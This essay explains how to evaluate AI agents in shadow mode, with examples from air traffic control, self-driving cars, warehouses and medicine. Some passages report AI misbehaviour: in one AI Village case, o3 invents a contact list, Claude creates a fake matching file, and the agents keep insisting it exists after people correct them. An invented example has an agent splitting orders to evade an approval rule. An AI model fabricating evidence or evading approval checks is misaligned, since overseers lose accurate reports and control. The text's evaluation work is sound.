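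The safety grades cover more than whether aircraft came too close, and the assessor's comments record no case in which they did. Aircraft in this airspace must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Trainees must also *ensure* separation by giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more. The assessor counted six times when Hawk failed to do this, plus one unsafe instruction.

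This standard suits shadow mode unusually well. For each proposal, evaluators can ask whether the aircraft would stay apart if it were carried out and no further instruction followed. They don't need to know what the agent would have done next, so they can judge a proposal that nobody carried out.

Other faults show up only when an agent has to follow through. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers commented aloud while Hawk and Falcon ran a simulated sector. One complaint was that Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when the aircraft could have returned to its own route. In an open-loop run, the real controller would probably have sent the aircraft back already, so this fault would not have shown up.

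In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview in an air traffic industry magazine, Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blamed processing power rather than the agent's method. That may be right, but an agent that can't finish its plan before the next radar update isn't ready for live traffic. A replay that waits for the agent's answer would hide this problem.

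#### The live trial

In January 2026, Keane, Pepper and colleagues described the trial as a future aim in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, calling it the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace. NASA's teams had shadowed live traffic with advisory tools in the 1990s, so the new element is an agent controlling a whole sector. Karp and Iannotta had reported that the data link would be fully in place by Easter 2025, but Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had only recently gained access to live data and was still developing the twin's ability to use them.

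The partners appear to have published no outcome by early December 2026. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, reports two prizes for the project but no live trial. In November, Procter and colleagues reported only on simulated exercises. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, wrote that the details of how agents might be deployed were still unspecified. The trial may have been delayed, or it may have taken place without a published report.

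If it does go ahead, a live feed will require the agent to work with forecast winds, late or missing data, and a deadline at every radar update, which recorded traffic can't do. Once the agent has given a few instructions, the aircraft in its sector will be arranged differently from those in the real one, so it will make little sense to compare its individual instructions with the controllers'. Evaluators could instead compare totals over the whole session, such as delays, estimated fuel burned and aircraft that left the sector at the wrong height.

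### Filling in the missing consequences on the road

Carmakers have faced the same problem, often with the roles reversed. In a self-driving car with a safety driver, the software drives until the person takes over, and engineers want to know what the software would have done next. A simulation of what would have happened otherwise is called a counterfactual simulation.

The best-known early example is from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers more than 6 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. When a driver took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not. It ran its software forward from the car's position and speed, and used models of how other road users would have reacted. The report lists 47 collisions and other contacts, 18 on the road and 29 in simulation.

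Waymo acknowledged that the simulated contacts were predictions. Engineers can rerun the car's own software, so that part of the prediction is fairly reliable. They can't rerun the other driver, so they need a model to estimate whether that driver would have braked and how hard, and a small change in the estimate can turn a near miss into a crash. More than half of the contacts in the report therefore rested on assumptions about people. Most such events last only seconds, which helps because a model of human reactions that works tolerably for five seconds may be useless for an hour.

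#### Preparing the branches in advance

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that avoids much of the step-by-step simulation. It starts from real recordings, as in an open-loop test, and adds artificial camera views of the same scene from nearby positions, headings and speeds. 3D Gaussian splatting generates these views before the test by building a three-dimensional model of the scene from photographs and drawing it from new angles.

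The software under test plans a path from the real view and from each of the artificial ones. The method then gives the most weight to the artificial starting points closest to where the software's plan would have taken the car. If the software tends to drift left, its score depends heavily on how well it plans when it starts too far left. This gives some evidence of whether the software can recover from its errors, which an ordinary open-loop test does not provide.

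The scores matched those from full closed-loop simulation more closely than the best earlier open-loop method's scores did, with an R² of 0.8 compared with 0.7. R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. The gain is modest, and the comparison was with simulation, not with driving on the road.

The idea could also apply to the refund agent. Before the run, staff could prepare several continuations of a typical case: the customer sends the photograph, refuses, gets angry, or disputes the charge with the bank. The agent would handle each one, and the evaluators would give most weight to the ones that the agent's own proposals made likely. This takes less work than simulating the customer fully, but evaluators can test only the continuations that staff thought of.

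#### Why recordings can mislead

Predicting what people will do is easier than predicting what they would have done if the system had acted differently. Suppose recordings show that oncoming drivers usually slow down when a car edges out into a junction. A model could learn that edging out makes people slow down. But careful drivers often edge out *because* they have seen the oncoming car slowing. Software that relied on the model would pull out in front of drivers who had no intention of stopping. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, since they would also show drivers edging out after the other car had begun to slow.

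Keane and colleagues say they want to justify using their air traffic twin for "what-if" estimation, meaning predictions of where aircraft would go under a given course of action. There is good reason to trust a well-tested twin of a sector for longer than a simulated customer, because pilots normally follow a controller's instructions and physics limits how an aircraft can respond. A customer who receives a request for a photograph has much more freedom.

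### Checking a twin before trusting it

A twin can look convincing and still have errors that make the agent seem better than it is, so operators need to test it before they use it to score anything. Keane and colleagues divide this testing into four parts, each of which depends on the one before. The first three compare the incoming data with the real world, the twin's replay with those data, and the twin's predictions with the replay. The fourth checks the connection to the agents and the means of assessing them. If a simulated aircraft ends up in the wrong place, operators can then trace the error to the radar data, the replay or the prediction. Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that their twin has passed, and their framework lists the evidence they still have to produce.

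The inputs need checking because small labelling errors can have large effects. Air traffic data sometimes contain "descend now" where the instruction was "descend when ready", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The Bluebird team corrects the label by using radar tracks to measure how long the pilot waited. For live data, Keane and colleagues recommend issuing a warning when the feed falls too far behind and comparing the live values with the historical record for the same period.

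Replaying past traffic with no agent tests whether every aircraft in the data appears in the twin, in the right place and under the right instructions. It also reveals what the twin can't represent. Bluebird's twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or instructions that apply only once an aircraft reaches a certain point, so an agent tested in it has never had to manage a queue of circling aircraft.

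The twin predicts each aircraft's path from a real starting point. The team measures how far the prediction falls ahead of, to the side of or above the real aircraft, then resets the prediction to the real record. They do this every six seconds, and also from one controller instruction to the next.

The predictions also need a baseline for comparison. Pepper and colleagues compared theirs with the industry's standard aircraft model, using a week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in airspeed fell from about 23 knots to 17, and the error in the rate of descent fell from 1,009 feet per minute to 566. That is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put the predicted altitude off by more than the vertical separation standard. The project's training data also come from the summer of 2019, so the comparison is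 only weak evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for traffic in 2026.

**Some checks of the twin should run as long as the agent will.** If the agent will control a sector for an hour, some checks should last an hour without a reset. A check that resets every six seconds is itself an open-loop test of the twin, and it can miss errors that build up. The Bluebird papers partly cover this by comparing whole descents. The distribution of descent times for simulated 737-800s differed from the real one by about 32 seconds on a standard measure, the Wasserstein distance. The papers set no pass mark for this figure.

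A twin's uncertainty estimates need checking as well as its average accuracy. Its 95% range should contain the real position in about 95 cases out of 100. A range that is too narrow makes risky plans look safe, and one that is too wide makes sensible plans look dangerous. Each aircraft type and manoeuvre has to be checked separately, because a good overall average can hide a bad model of one of them.

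**It helps to find cases where people chose differently.** Records of a real operation contain only the situations that the incumbents' choices produced, and an agent's choices may lead to others. Data from the training college partly address this, because many trainees handled the same exercises with different instructions. Pepper and colleagues fed the trainees' instructions into the twin and compared the resulting flights with those in the college's simulator. In all 31 practice exercises, the average differences were well within the limits that instructors had suggested, 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. In the three assessed exercises, Carvell and colleagues found between 92% and 100% of aircraft within the limits, and they checked the rest by hand. This is good evidence that the exam in the twin closely matched the college's, but weaker evidence about real airspace,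 because the comparison was with another simulator.

The shop could use the same approach on a simulated customer. Some staff will have asked for photographs and others won't have. If 60% of real customers sent one when asked, but 95% of simulated customers did, the simulated customers comply too often. If no member of staff has ever asked, the records can't show how real customers would respond.

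Asking the people who do the work can reveal problems that average errors may not show. Controllers who saw early versions of the twin told the team that aircraft would not have entered at a certain point, or that a sector was the wrong shape.

**The twin should be tested together with each agent.** An agent like Falcon searches for plans that score well, and some plans may score well only because the model is wrong. Rerunning a plan with different winds, pilot delays and rates of climb would help expose these. Keane and colleagues assume for now that they can check the twin separately from the agents, but warn that the two together may behave in ways that neither does alone.

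**Operators should decide in advance when to stop trusting the twin.** They should write down the range of conditions in which they have tested it and monitor whether the live operation stays within that range. When a storm closes half the sector or the data feed falls behind, the results from that point on shouldn't count towards the agent's score. The agent can still make proposals from the real state at every step.

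## Observing several coupled agents together

A shadow run that covers one agent at a time can miss failures that only two agents together would cause. Suppose the shop keeps its stock in two warehouses that send surplus pallets to the same overflow depot. Each warehouse has an agent in shadow mode that proposes when to send pallets and how many. One morning, each warehouse has 8 surplus pallets. Both agents check the depot at the same time, see 10 free spaces and propose to send all 8. Either proposal would work alone, but carrying out both would leave 6 of the 16 pallets without space.

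The two human planners avoided this with a phone call. North sent its 8 pallets in the morning, and south waited until the afternoon, after a large order had cleared the depot. An evaluator who scores the agents one at a time will compare each proposal with what that warehouse's planner did. If the comparison covers the destination, the number of pallets and the date, both agents get full marks. If it also covers the hour, the south agent's proposal counts as too early. But a reviewer who checked what the agent could see at 9:00 would find 10 free spaces and probably accept the proposal.

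### One ledger for every proposal

Evaluators can catch the problem by applying all the proposals to one shared ledger, which tracks how things would stand if every proposal took effect.

| Time | Event | Free spaces in the real depot | Free spaces in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Both agents check the depot | 10 | 10 |
| 9:01 | North agent proposes to send 8 pallets | 10 | 2 |
| 9:02 | South agent proposes to send 8 pallets | 10 | −6 |

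Software can flag the negative balance and log the two proposals as a joint failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives outline code for a shadow test with one new policy, one production controller and a safety model. With coupled agents, the safety check has to use the ledger, because each proposal would pass a check against the real depot. If the ledger records compensation as well as space, the check will also catch the refund and the replacement for the same cracked kettle.

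The ledger has to leave out a planner's move when an agent's proposal replaces it. If north's planner really sends 8 pallets at 9:30, and the ledger already contains the north agent's proposal to send them, counting both would show a shortage that neither the people nor the agents caused.

Deciding what the agents should see is harder. In service, the south agent would find out about north's pallets as soon as the depot's system updated. If the update takes five minutes, two proposals made a minute apart will collide, but two made an hour apart won't, because the second agent will see only 2 free spaces and can propose something else. The ledger will therefore show too many collisions if the agents never see it and too few if they see it instantly. The best choice is to show them the ledger with the same delay as the real system.

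A ledger of a few quantities takes far fewer resources than a digital twin, but it can't predict how anyone would react. It also drifts from the real depot as proposals accumulate, so evaluators need to reset it regularly, preferably at a quiet time such as overnight.

### Which agents to shadow together

The simplest arrangement is **one shadowed agent beside a live team**. The agent sees what its colleagues write and do, so evaluators can check whether it understands their notes and notices when somebody has already dealt with a case. But nobody answers its questions, and its colleagues do all the coordinating. The ledger is also less reliable here. If only the south agent is in shadow mode, the ledger will add that agent's 8 proposed pallets to the 8 that north's planner sent, and show a collision. Had the south agent been live, the planner might have seen its pallets coming and waited.

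Many companies will probably start with this arrangement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, drew on interviews with companies and found that few were deliberately connecting agents. Most of the agents that interacted did so through shared documents, calendars or code. A shadowed agent can read other agents' work through all of these channels without replying.

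When a whole team runs in shadow mode, the agents exchange messages over a private channel that reaches no live agent or employee. They can ask each other questions, hand over work and disagree, and evaluators can read every message.

*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes software that automatically tests new arrangements of agents in shadow mode. When one agent in a live system becomes overloaded, the software designs two specialised agents to replace it, then gives the next five tasks to both the old arrangement and the new one. Users receive only the old arrangement's answers. The new arrangement takes over if it succeeds at least as often and is either faster or exposes less sensitive data.

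Five tasks provide very little evidence. If the old arrangement succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 80%, and their failures are unrelated, the new one will match or beat the old one's success count on five tasks about half the time. The trial also doubles calls to the language model while it lasts.

Running a whole team of agents in shadow mode shows the most about how they coordinate, but their work also drifts furthest from real events because each agent builds on the others' unexecuted proposals.

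Operators can run **a mixture of live and shadowed agents** by promoting some of a team and keeping the rest in shadow mode. The shadowed agents see their live teammates' real actions and timing, but the live agents can't respond to them. If the live north agent asks how many pallets to expect from south, the shadowed south agent's answer is only logged, and the planner has to reply. To test how the conversation would continue, operators can run a second copy of the north agent in shadow mode. Its history will soon differ from the live agent's, so its replies are only a guess at what the live agent would write.

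### How often a whole team is right

A team of agents can score poorly even when each agent scores well. If ten agents are each right in 95% of cases and their errors are independent, all ten will be right in only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40%, at least one agent is wrong, which may be enough to spoil the result.

Agents that run on the same model or read the same faulty data will share some of their errors. In the table, each agent is still right 95% of the time, but a varying share of its errors comes from causes that make all ten agents wrong at once.

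| Share of each agent's errors common to all ten | All ten right | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Almost never |
| Half | 75% | 2.5% |
| All | 95% | 5% |

Every row has an average of 0.5 wrong agents per case, so when agents err on the same cases, fewer cases contain a mistake and the whole team is more likely to be right. But shared errors are dangerous when the agents are supposed to check each other, since a reviewing agent with the same blind spot will approve the mistake. The chance that all ten agents are right can also be lower than 60%. If no two agents were ever wrong on the same case, all ten would be right in only half the cases.

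A joint log of two agents' decisions can show whether their errors are independent. Suppose each agent gets 5% of the same 2,000 cases wrong. If the errors were independent, both agents would be wrong in about 5 cases (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the log contains 40 such cases, the errors probably share a cause, and evaluators should look for it there.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim et al., in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The 60% figure can't go straight into the table, though, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

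### What a joint log can show

#### Conflicts and duplicated work

Evaluators should count conflicts between agents before another system resolves them. If two agents try to refund the same order, the payment system might reject the second refund, and the final record would show no conflict.

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) shows how to count coordination failures in a simulation where agents choose tasks. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest keeps it and the others lose a turn. The paper counts both the tasks chosen by more than one agent and the agents left idle, so three agents choosing one task produce one conflict and two idle agents. Across several learning methods, teams with nearly the same total reward could differ greatly in how they coordinated.

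Cardei and colleagues also warn that a low conflict count may only mean that the agents are doing little. In a shadow run, a team that escalates everything to people will have no conflicts. Evaluators should therefore report conflicts as a share of the occasions when two agents could have conflicted, and also report how much work the team proposed to complete.

#### Deadlocks

A deadlock occurs when each agent holds something that another needs, so none can continue. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests for deadlocks with a classic puzzle. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up their left forks at once, none of them can eat.

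The researchers tested five language models, with all the agents in a group running on the same model. When the agents acted simultaneously, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% of episodes for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13% of episodes. When the agents took turns, three of the five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, never deadlocked.

These models are now old, and each rate comes from only 20 or 30 episodes, but the effect of timing still matters for the design of a shadow run. Test software often calls agents one after another because it is simpler, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash that would have hidden the problem completely. The ledger also has to record which agent holds what, because agents in shadow mode don't actually take forks, and without that record a deadlock can't occur.

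The private channel also needs to allow the same amount of discussion as the real one. With three rounds of messages before each action, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no deadlocks in 20 episodes. With one round, it deadlocked in 87% of episodes, about as often as with no messages. A shadow run that allowed more discussion than the agents will have in service would make them look better coordinated than they are.

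A single overall score can also hide deadlocks. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) uses the same puzzle and reports that an episode can earn a high reward even if nobody eats. Evaluators therefore need to report deadlocks and completed work separately.

#### Contradictory pictures of the situation

Two agents can also act on conflicting data about the same facts. Logging the values each agent used is the direct way to detect this. If, at the same moment, the north agent's proposal relied on 10 free spaces and the south agent's on 4, at least one agent had old or wrong data.

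An agent's beliefs about its teammates are harder to check. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), suggests asking each agent to forecast in one sentence what the others will do, then comparing the forecasts with what happens. In a whole-team shadow run, evaluators can compare the forecasts with the teammates' proposals. Asking for a forecast may make an agent coordinate better, so it is safer to ask in only a sample of cases and score those separately.

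Sometimes a team of agents agrees on something false. The 2026 report describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

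Using different models from more than one company did not prevent this failure. A shadow run could reproduce such a failure only if the agents' files and memories carried over from one case to the next. Many tests wipe both after every case to keep the results comparable. It makes sense to run some of the team for days without a reset, even though those results will be harder to score.

### What agents learn only by acting on each other

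Running even a whole team of agents in shadow mode can't show how they would adapt to each other's real actions over time. Research on offline multi-agent learning, in which agents learn to cooperate from fixed recordings without acting, shows why this limitation matters.

Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, give an example with two agents. One chooses a number x, the other chooses a number y, and their shared reward is R = xy. They do well if x and y are both positive or both negative.

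Suppose both agents currently choose 0.2, for a reward of 0.04. They then learn from a recording in which x was 0.5 and y was −0.5. Each agent treats its partner's recorded choice as fixed, so agent x lowers its number and agent y raises its own. If each number moves by 0.5, x becomes −0.3 and y becomes 0.7, and the reward falls to −0.21. Each agent has improved its response to the partner in the recording, but its actual partner has moved too. If they had learned from each other's current choices of 0.2, both would have raised their numbers and the reward would have increased.

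The risk grows with the amount of interaction between the agents. If the reward were x + y, each agent should choose a larger number whatever its partner did, so no recording could mislead them. In a more complicated game that Tilbury and colleagues analyse, the agents cannot learn the best choices from recordings that average zero, however many they have.

Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, confirm that more varied data isn't enough. Their recordings for the multiplication game covered the full range of choices, but the standard method still settled on a poor result. They attribute this to a lack of co-adaptation, in which each agent's changes affect what the others learn next. Their method generates artificial recordings that resemble what the agents would do now, and updates them as the agents change. It solved both of the two-agent games they tried.

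The method worked less consistently on simulated robots in which several agents controlled different joints. It helped most when the original recordings included good performances. With poorer recordings, it did no better than using artificial data that did not reflect the agents' current behaviour.

These experiments are about training, so they don't measure how much a shadow run would mislead an evaluator. But an operator who uses shadow logs to tune each agent separately creates much the same conditions. Suppose the logs show that each planner usually gives way when the other has an urgent delivery. The operator then tunes each agent to go first when it has an urgent delivery, because the other planner gave way in the logs. When both have urgent deliveries, both agents will try to go first. Another six months of logs wouldn't show how the two agents respond to each other, because the planners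 would still be coordinating by phone.

A shared ledger of proposed moves lets each agent respond to its teammates, which restores some of the interaction missing in shadow mode. Observing the rest requires letting the agents act on each other in a simulation or with limited authority in the live operation.

### The Gradient Institute's failure modes

The 2025 report describes a selection of six ways a team of language-model agents can fail even when one organisation controls all of them, and gives an invented example of each. A shadow run can expose some of these failures better than others.

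| Failure mode | The report's example | What a shadow run can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent reads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and others order materials and book lorries to match | Most of it, with the whole team in shadow. A single shadowed agent has nobody to pass its error to |
| Communication failures | An engineering agent calls a damaged substation "stable", and another tells the public that power is back | Misread messages on the private channel. Messages that an agent should have sent but didn't are harder to spot |
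| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new fraud | Shared errors, if the fraud occurs during the run and somebody later identifies it |
| Conformity bias | A panel of agents falls in behind the first one's marketing plan | Changes of mind, if evaluators also record each agent's answer before the discussion |
| Deficient theory of mind (failure to model what others know or will do) | One agent orders large stocks of a games console while another raises its price by 250% | The conflicting proposals, but not the lost sales |
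| Mixed motives | One agent splits orders into $9,999 lots to avoid another's $10,000 approval rule | Perhaps the first moves. The escalation depends on each agent seeing the other's moves take effect |

Shadow mode is probably most useful for the first two modes, because evaluators can follow an error from one agent's message into the next agent's proposal. Later agents are unlikely to catch many errors. The 2026 report cites a test by Barrak in which three agents planned, carried out and criticised work in turn. A flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

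The mixed-motives example is the hardest to reproduce in shadow mode. The agent starts splitting orders only after its teammate introduces the approval rule, and the teammate introduces the rule only because earlier orders tied up cash. If people keep placing the real orders, cash never runs short and neither agent has a reason to escalate. A long run with a ledger of cash and stock might show some of this behavior, but a simulation is a better way to look for it.

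#### Staged testing

Reid and colleagues recommended four stages of testing in 2025:

1. Simplified simulations that show how the agents handle shared problems and trade-offs.
2. Sandboxed testing, with realistic conditions but complete isolation.
3. A pilot, with real but limited work and extra human oversight.
4. Full deployment with monitoring.

A shadow run fits between the second and third stages, since it combines a sandbox's isolation with a pilot's live inputs. If its results differ from the sandbox's, for instance if it shows several deadlocks where the sandbox showed none, operators should find out why before moving on. The report also warns that close human oversight during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. That risk is greater in a shadow run, because people do all the real coordinating.

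For simulations, the report suggests multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated cases end in a collision and the operator chooses a factor of 3, the operator plans for a 6% collision rate. The report gives no standard value, but recommends a larger factor for a complex setting than for a well-tested, narrow one. An operator could apply the same method to a shadow run's collision rate, using a larger factor if the ledger leaves out much of what the agents share.

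The 2026 report advises starting with few agents and a narrow set of actions, then adding more as confidence grows. It also recommends introducing faults, such as a missing teammate, a late reply or two tools that contradict each other. That work belongs in the sandbox, because testers in a shadow run have to wait for real faults to occur. A team of agents can also reach different results from the same starting point, so testers need to repeat each scenario. Each live situation occurs only once in a shadow run, but evaluators can replay the recorded inputs afterwards to see how much the team's proposals vary.

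### Promotion makes old evidence stale

According to the 2025 report, any agent needs re-testing after a software update. When an agent is promoted, its teammates also need re-testing, even if their own software hasn't changed, because the promotion changes the situations they face.

Suppose the shop promotes the north agent. The south agent, still in shadow mode, has been right 98% of the time when the depot had plenty of room and 80% when it was nearly full. While the planners ran both warehouses, the depot was nearly full on 10% of days, so the south agent's overall score was about 96% (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80). The north agent sends pallets earlier than the planner did, and the depot is now nearly full on 60% of days. The south agent hasn't changed, but its expected score falls to about 87%, which means its error rate more than triples.

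Operators can make this kind of estimate before the promotion if the old log contains enough days with a nearly full depot. It is only a first estimate, because the 80% may also be out of date. On the days in the old log, a planner had filled the depot and would have phoned about an urgent delivery, but the north agent might send a message in a different form or none at all.

Some of the earlier evidence still holds after an agent goes live. If the south agent could read a delivery note correctly last month, it can probably still do so. The ledger helps to show which other agents are affected, since two agents whose proposals never touch the same entry are less likely to be coupled. When agents do share an entry, operators should start a new shadow run beside the newly live agent and judge coordination on the new results. Every log entry therefore needs to record which agents were live at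 the time and their versions.

Ten agents that can each be live or in shadow mode have 1,024 combinations, far too many to observe. Promoting them one at a time produces only 11 combinations, including the starting one, so the order of promotion determines which combinations need evidence. Demoting an agent also changes the combination. If the shop returns the north agent to shadow mode after a year, the evidence about the south agent from before the north agent went live may still not apply, because the planners may have stopped phoning each other.

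## Scoring proposals against what people did and what followed

At the end of a shadow run, the operators have both the agent's and the incumbent's decisions on the same cases. How often the two match is a poor measure of accuracy. If the incumbent's decisions count as correct, no agent can score higher than the incumbent, and an agent that repeats the incumbent's mistakes gets credit for them.

### Agreement and correctness

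Suppose the refund agent and the shop's staff handle the same 1,000 requests and reach the same decision in 920. Independent reviewers examine the other 80 and find that the agent was right in 50, the staff in 20 and neither in 10. The reviewers also check a random sample of the agreements and find that both were wrong in 4%. If that rate holds for all 920, about 37 of the agreements are shared mistakes.

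| Type of case | Cases | Agent right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, both right (estimate) | 883 | 883 | 883 |
| Agreed, both wrong (estimate) | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Differed, agent right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Differed, staff right | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Differed, neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **933** | **903** |

The agent and the staff agree in 92% of cases, but the agent is right in about 93% and the staff in about 90%. If the staff had been right in 50 of the disagreements and the agent in 20, their accuracy rates would be reversed and agreement would still be 92%.

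The sample of agreements affects both scores equally, so the gap of 30 cases comes entirely from the disagreements. An operator can therefore skip the sample if the only question is which of the two is better, but needs it to judge whether the agent is good enough to act alone. Without it, the agent would appear to be right 97% of the time. The 4% error rate in the sample is uncertain. If it came from 8 mistakes in 200 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

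Laboratories that test new diagnostic kits call rechecking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution". Each review can either raise the agent's initial score of 92% or leave it unchanged, while mistakes the agent shares with people go undetected because those cases are not rechecked. Even an agent that guessed at random would score higher after such reviews. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade-press article, draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called the method inadequate by itself for judging a new test against an imperfect standard. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an appendix on the method's problems.

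Agreement also looks high whenever one decision is much more common than the rest. If staff pay 95% of claims in full, an agent that pays every claim in full will agree with them 95% of the time without catching a bad one. So it makes sense to report the scores separately for claims that staff paid in full, reduced and refused.

### Making the comparison fair

Operators should write down the measures before they see any proposals. The shop should decide what counts as one case, how close two refunds must be to count as the same, which mistakes are serious and what score would be good enough. Otherwise it could easily decide afterwards that a $15 refund was "close enough" to $30. It should measure seriousness separately because the 50 cases the agent got right might all concern a few dollars, while one of the 20 it got wrong might be a $3,000 fraud.

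*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a medical benchmark from November 2026, tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing problems, putting each question to each chatbot twice. The researchers fixed the reference answers, outcome definitions and statistical plan before generating any of the 900 responses, and changed no scoring rule afterwards. This is easier with a fixed list of questions than with live cases, because a shop can't write a reference answer for a complaint it hasn't received. It can still decide in advance what rules reviewers will use to reach one.

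The staff have to be kept from seeing the system's proposals until the comparison ends, or their decisions won't be independent of the system's. Someone else should collect the proposals so that the staff don't see them by accident.

#### Matching

Evaluators then need to match each proposal with a staff decision, which is often difficult. For example, the agent may propose a refund at 9:00, while a staff member waits for a photograph and pays at 9:40. If the photograph changed the answer, the comparison is unfair because the agent had less information. Evaluators can instead compare the staff member's decision with the agent's latest proposal before 9:40, and score speed separately.

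The comparison should also include cases where only the agent or only the staff acted. Suppose the agent proposes 40 refunds that no customer requested and staff did not pay. A program that looks only for pairs of refunds will drop all 40, which may be the agent's worst errors. It will also drop refunds that staff paid and the agent missed. The safest approach is to start from a list of all cases and record "no action" as a decision.

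#### Adjudicating

Reviewing works best when the reviewers don't know whose decision they are judging. Clues to the source have to be removed first, because a language model's apology to a customer rarely looks like one written by a busy employee. In the benchmark of chatbots, an investigator who took no part in the scoring removed model names, timestamps and formatting that could identify the model, gave each response a random code and shuffled the order. A shop could have reviewers judge only the amount and the reason, presented in a standard form, and score the wording separately.

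In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) tested a model this way on past visits to doctors in the Penn Medicine health system. The model suggests diagnoses and orders, such as blood tests and scans. Ten clinicians reviewed a total of 799 visits. For each visit, they saw one list, without knowing whether it came from one of two versions of the model or from the clinician who had seen the patient. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything missing.

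The reviewers also found fault with the clinicians' own diagnoses, with a median of one objection or omission per visit, the same as for both versions of the model. On average, the main version drew about 0.3 more objections per visit than the clinicians, within the margin of one the team had set in advance. For orders it drew 1.3 more, which exceeded the margin. This may be partly because it suggested more orders, a median of six against the clinicians' four. Streiffer and colleagues also point out that two different tests can both be appropriate. Reviewers therefore need a way to record that both answers were acceptable, that neither was, or that they can't tell.

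The study also illustrates why shared mistakes need checking. Streiffer and colleagues trained the model to imitate what clinicians had done, and they warn that it may reproduce the clinicians' habits, including their tendency to overlook certain conditions in some groups of patients. An agent trained on the shop's old tickets has the same weakness, so it and the staff will probably agree on a wrong answer more often than if it had been trained on data from elsewhere.

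Reviewers should judge whether an answer is correct, rather than how much they like it. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked five hospital physicians to rate answers to their own difficult cases. The physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the cited literature. They gave the language models' answers a median rating of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. This is weak evidence against blinding, because the study was small, the blinded and open stages used different cases, and the physicians had questioned the models themselves in the open stage.

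A few more precautions cost little:

- Reviewers see only what the agent and the staff could have known at the time. If they know that the customer later disputed the charge, refusing the refund will look worse than it was.
- The sampled agreements go into the same pile as the disagreements. A reviewer who knows that two people differed over a case will look harder for a mistake.
- Two reviewers judge each case separately, and a third settles the differences. The rate at which the first two differ shows how far to trust the result. If they differ on a fifth of the cases, a three-point lead for the agent may not mean much.
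- Evaluators can check more of the agreements in which a mistake would be costly, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the overall rate.

### A silent trial in Toronto

Scoring live cases can reveal faults that have nothing to do with judgement. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Kwong and colleagues tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidneys caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases clear up by themselves and others need surgery, but finding out which can take years of ultrasound scans and sometimes tests that involve catheters and radiation. The team wanted the model to predict from early ultrasound images which kidneys were obstructed.

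Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The model gives each kidney a score, and doctors choose a threshold above which the score counts as a warning. The curve plots the share of obstructed kidneys the model correctly flags against the share of unobstructed kidneys it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen obstructed kidney scores higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

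On a random fifth of the original data, the AUROC was 0.90. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while separate researchers recorded the model's predictions for 523 kidneys. The AUROC in the trial was 0.50. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney, so it caught all 136 obstructed ones and raised a false alarm for the other 387.

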